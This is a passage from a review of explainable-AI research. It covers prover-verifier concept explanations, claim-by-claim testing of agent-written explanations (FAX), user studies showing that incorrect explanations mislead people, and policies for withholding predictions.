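- A cooperative prover picks a few concepts that should lead to the right class.
- An adversarial prover picks a few concepts that should lead to a wrong class.
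- A verifier receives the scores of the chosen concepts, without any sign of which prover chose them, and either names a class or rejects.

Training rewards the verifier for naming the right class when the concepts come from the cooperative prover. If they come from the adversary, the verifier is also rewarded for rejecting. After training, classifying a new image requires only the cooperative prover and the verifier.

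The adversary prevents the other two networks from developing a code. Without it, the cooperative prover could pick "tail" from every photograph of a wolf and "ears" from every photograph of a husky, even though both animals have tails and ears. The verifier would always be right, but the explanations would be meaningless. The adversary can exploit this code by picking "ears" from a photograph of a wolf, so the verifier must learn to reject such evidence.

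For each class, the completeness error c is how often the verifier fails to name the class when the cooperative prover picks concepts from an image that belongs to it. The soundness error s is how often the adversary gets the verifier to name the class for an image that doesn't belong to it. If both are small, a theorem by Wäldchen and colleagues gives a lower limit on the precision of the chosen concepts. Precision is the chance that another image with the same scores on those concepts agrees with the first on whether it belongs to the class. The limit is

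precision ≥ 1 − c − rs / (1 − c + rs/B),

where B measures how unequal the class sizes are. The number r grows if the adversary is worse at searching than the cooperative prover. It also grows if a set of concepts can be concentrated in a few images of one class and spread over many images outside it.

For example, suppose c is 5%, s is 1% and the classes are equally large. The theorem then guarantees a precision of at least 94% if r is 1, but only 70% if r is 32. In general, r can't be estimated from data, and Turan and colleagues do not calculate the limit for their experiments. They report accuracy, the share of images the verifier classifies correctly from the cooperative prover's concepts, and soundness, how often the adversary fails to make the verifier name a wrong class.

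| Dataset | Ordinary network | CBM with linear head | CBM with non-linear head | Neural Concept Verifier | Its soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scenes, 3 classes | 97.9% | 95.4% | 98.1% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Generated scenes, 7 classes | 98.7% | 89.1% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 75.4% | 79.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 67.0% | 99.9% |
| Photographs labelled by logical rules | 65.8% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 75.4% | 97.9% |

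The Neural Concept Verifier is more accurate than the ordinary network on three of the five datasets. Some of its lead over the CBMs on photographs may come from a difference in inputs, because the CBMs received a sparse version of the concept scores while the provers could select from the full set.

High soundness means little without high accuracy, since a verifier that always rejects is perfectly sound. An earlier version of the game, which uses pixels instead of concepts, had a soundness of 96.3% on CIFAR-100 but an accuracy of only 15.3%. The accuracy figures count rejections as errors, so they don't distinguish abstentions from wrong labels.

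The guarantee is relative to the concept scores supplied, so it does not rule out leakage in those scores. The scores for the photographs, which come from CLIP, are also continuous and almost never repeat exactly, so a single arbitrary score may be enough to identify an image and therefore its class. That score would then have perfect precision no matter what the concept means. Turan and colleagues accept that precision is hard to estimate for such scores and treat the theory as motivation for their method, not as a measured result. They also state that the guarantee is not causal.

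To test whether the game discourages shortcuts, one experiment trained the Neural Concept Verifier on scenes in which an irrelevant attribute went with a class, as snow went with wolves. In the version with three classes, its accuracy was 99.4% on scenes with the shortcut but 94.2% on scenes without it, where the CBM with a non-linear head got 95.0%. When 1% of the training scenes lacked the shortcut, the Neural Concept Verifier's accuracy on scenes without it rose to 97.1%, while the CBM's was 94.8%. This makes sense because a shortcut that never fails in the training data is good evidence there, and the adversary needs exceptions to exploit.

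### Testing an explanation claim by claim

Language-model agents can also write explanations of other models. They choose explanation tools, run them and summarise the results, so a tool's errors and the agent's guesses can end up in fluent prose. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) adds a checking step called FAX. It splits the draft into separate claims and marks those that rest on unreliable tools or on the agent's general knowledge. It then runs up to three tests of each marked claim on the model being explained.

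Suppose the draft claims that a game-playing model made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. The agent can remove the iron from the scene and run the model again. If the model still makes the pickaxe, the claim counts as refuted, and the agent removes or rewrites it. If the model changes its action as the claim predicts, the claim counts as corroborated and can stay. If the test is invalid, fails or gives an ambiguous result, the claim is inconclusive, and the agent must leave it out or express the uncertainty. FAX can therefore abstain on a single claim based on a test rather than a confidence score.

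The researchers tried this on Crafter, an open-world game, with three models trained to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid attacking monsters. To score an explanation, they had a language model use it to make five predictions about what the game-playing model would do in altered scenes, then ran the game-playing model to see how many were right. FAX scored 0.46, compared with 0.17 for the same agent without the check and 0.20 for the best earlier method. The agent scored 0.18 when it reflected on its draft instead of testing it. An automatic judge gave every agent at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency, so fluency did not indicate faithfulness.

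More than half of the predictions based on FAX's explanations were still wrong. The gain may come partly from seeing the model in more situations, because the scoring alters scenes with the same tool that FAX uses for its tests. Kim and colleagues did not include an agent that ran the model equally often without testing particular claims. The check raised token use from about 14,900 to 38,700 per question. No people took part in the evaluation.

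A second experiment shows how general knowledge can raise scores on a test of faithfulness. On three familiar tabular datasets, a language model with no access to the explained model scored 0.74, above FAX's 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers then retrained the explained models without their most important feature. The language model without access fell from 0.78 to 0.54 on the reoffending data, while FAX's average over the three datasets barely changed, at 0.71.

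Testing one claim at a time can also wrongly reject a true claim. If either of two features is enough for the prediction, removing only one changes nothing. Removing iron from a game takes one command, but photographs are much harder to edit cleanly, so tests of many claims about visual concepts might be inconclusive.

### How people respond to poor and missing explanations

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled how wrong an explanation was. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A peak in one short stretch of the graph meant class A and a valley meant class B, but the rest of the graph contained random peaks and valleys. One of four groups saw a heat map that correctly marked the stretch that decided the class. For the other three, the researchers shifted the heat map so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of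 it covered that stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new graphs.

| Share of the heat map in the right place | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

The group at 85% predicted correctly 62.5% of the time, not clearly different from the first group's result. At 70% and 55%, people did hardly better than guessing, yet more than a third of them said they understood how the AI worked. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the bad heat maps created this false impression. Even with correct explanations, only 23 of the 51 people in the first group got at least 16 of the 20 graphs right.

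Poor explanations can also lead to worse decisions. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants first chose the right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion from an AI. Those without experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time when the suggestion came with a text explanation. Those with experience switched most often when it came with a bar chart, 59.0% of the time.

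People's opinion of an explanation does little to protect them from a bad one. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), participants saw explanations that supported the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Those who trusted the AI more did worse, as did those who found the explanations more helpful. These are correlations, so weaker participants may have relied on the AI more. Participants did best with explanations that highlighted parts of the input, although they found these less helpful than explanations written by people.

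In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of health-related fact-checking, AI advice changed people's beliefs roughly as much with no explanation as with a bad one. More plausible explanations persuaded people more on average, but the advice itself had a much larger effect. Removing a bad explanation may therefore do little to reduce misplaced trust in a wrong prediction.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people played blackjack with advice from a CBM. Some saw only the suggested move. Others also saw concepts such as the total value of their cards, and some of these people could correct the concepts. The model was right 99% of the time for half the groups and 81% of the time for the other half. Concept explanations made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve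 their decisions. Being able to correct concepts often increased trust, which was sometimes misplaced. Only 23 of the 52 people who could correct concepts did so. With eight groups of about 13 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

### Withholding the explanation or the prediction too

When an explanation fails a check, a system can still give the prediction, as the Sidecar CBM does, or withhold both the prediction and the explanation, as REX does. The better policy depends partly on how accurate the model is on the cases it can't explain. Suppose a check rejects the explanations for 300 cases. Passing them to a person who is right on 90% of them leads to 30 errors. Giving the model's predictions instead leads to 15 errors if the model is right on 95% of these cases, but 120 if it is right on only 60%. This is another reason to measure accuracy separately for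 the cases without an acceptable explanation.

Giving the prediction alone makes sense when mistakes do little harm or somebody will check the label anyway, as in sorting a photo collection. It also makes sense when the vocabulary is known to be incomplete, because a missing concept doesn't make the label wrong. Withholding both the prediction and the explanation is better when someone has to justify the decision, as with lenders who must give rejected applicants the main reasons, or when the explanation is used to catch bad reasons, such as a defendant's race. Somebody must then be available to decide instead.

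A third policy is to adapt to the user by showing explanations that support the AI's answer only when the user's trust is low. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes this because such explanations can cause over-reliance. It hypothesises that the policy would stop people from ignoring good advice without making them accept much more bad advice. The policy would be risky with unchecked explanations, since a plausible but unfaithful one could persuade a user who was right to be sceptical.

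If a system gives a prediction without an explanation, it should show a message that no reliable explanation is available and give its accuracy on such cases, because people may otherwise trust the prediction as much as any other. Neither Baer and colleagues nor Furby and colleagues tested such a message. The blackjack players who never saw explanations may behave differently from people who usually get one and notice when it is missing.
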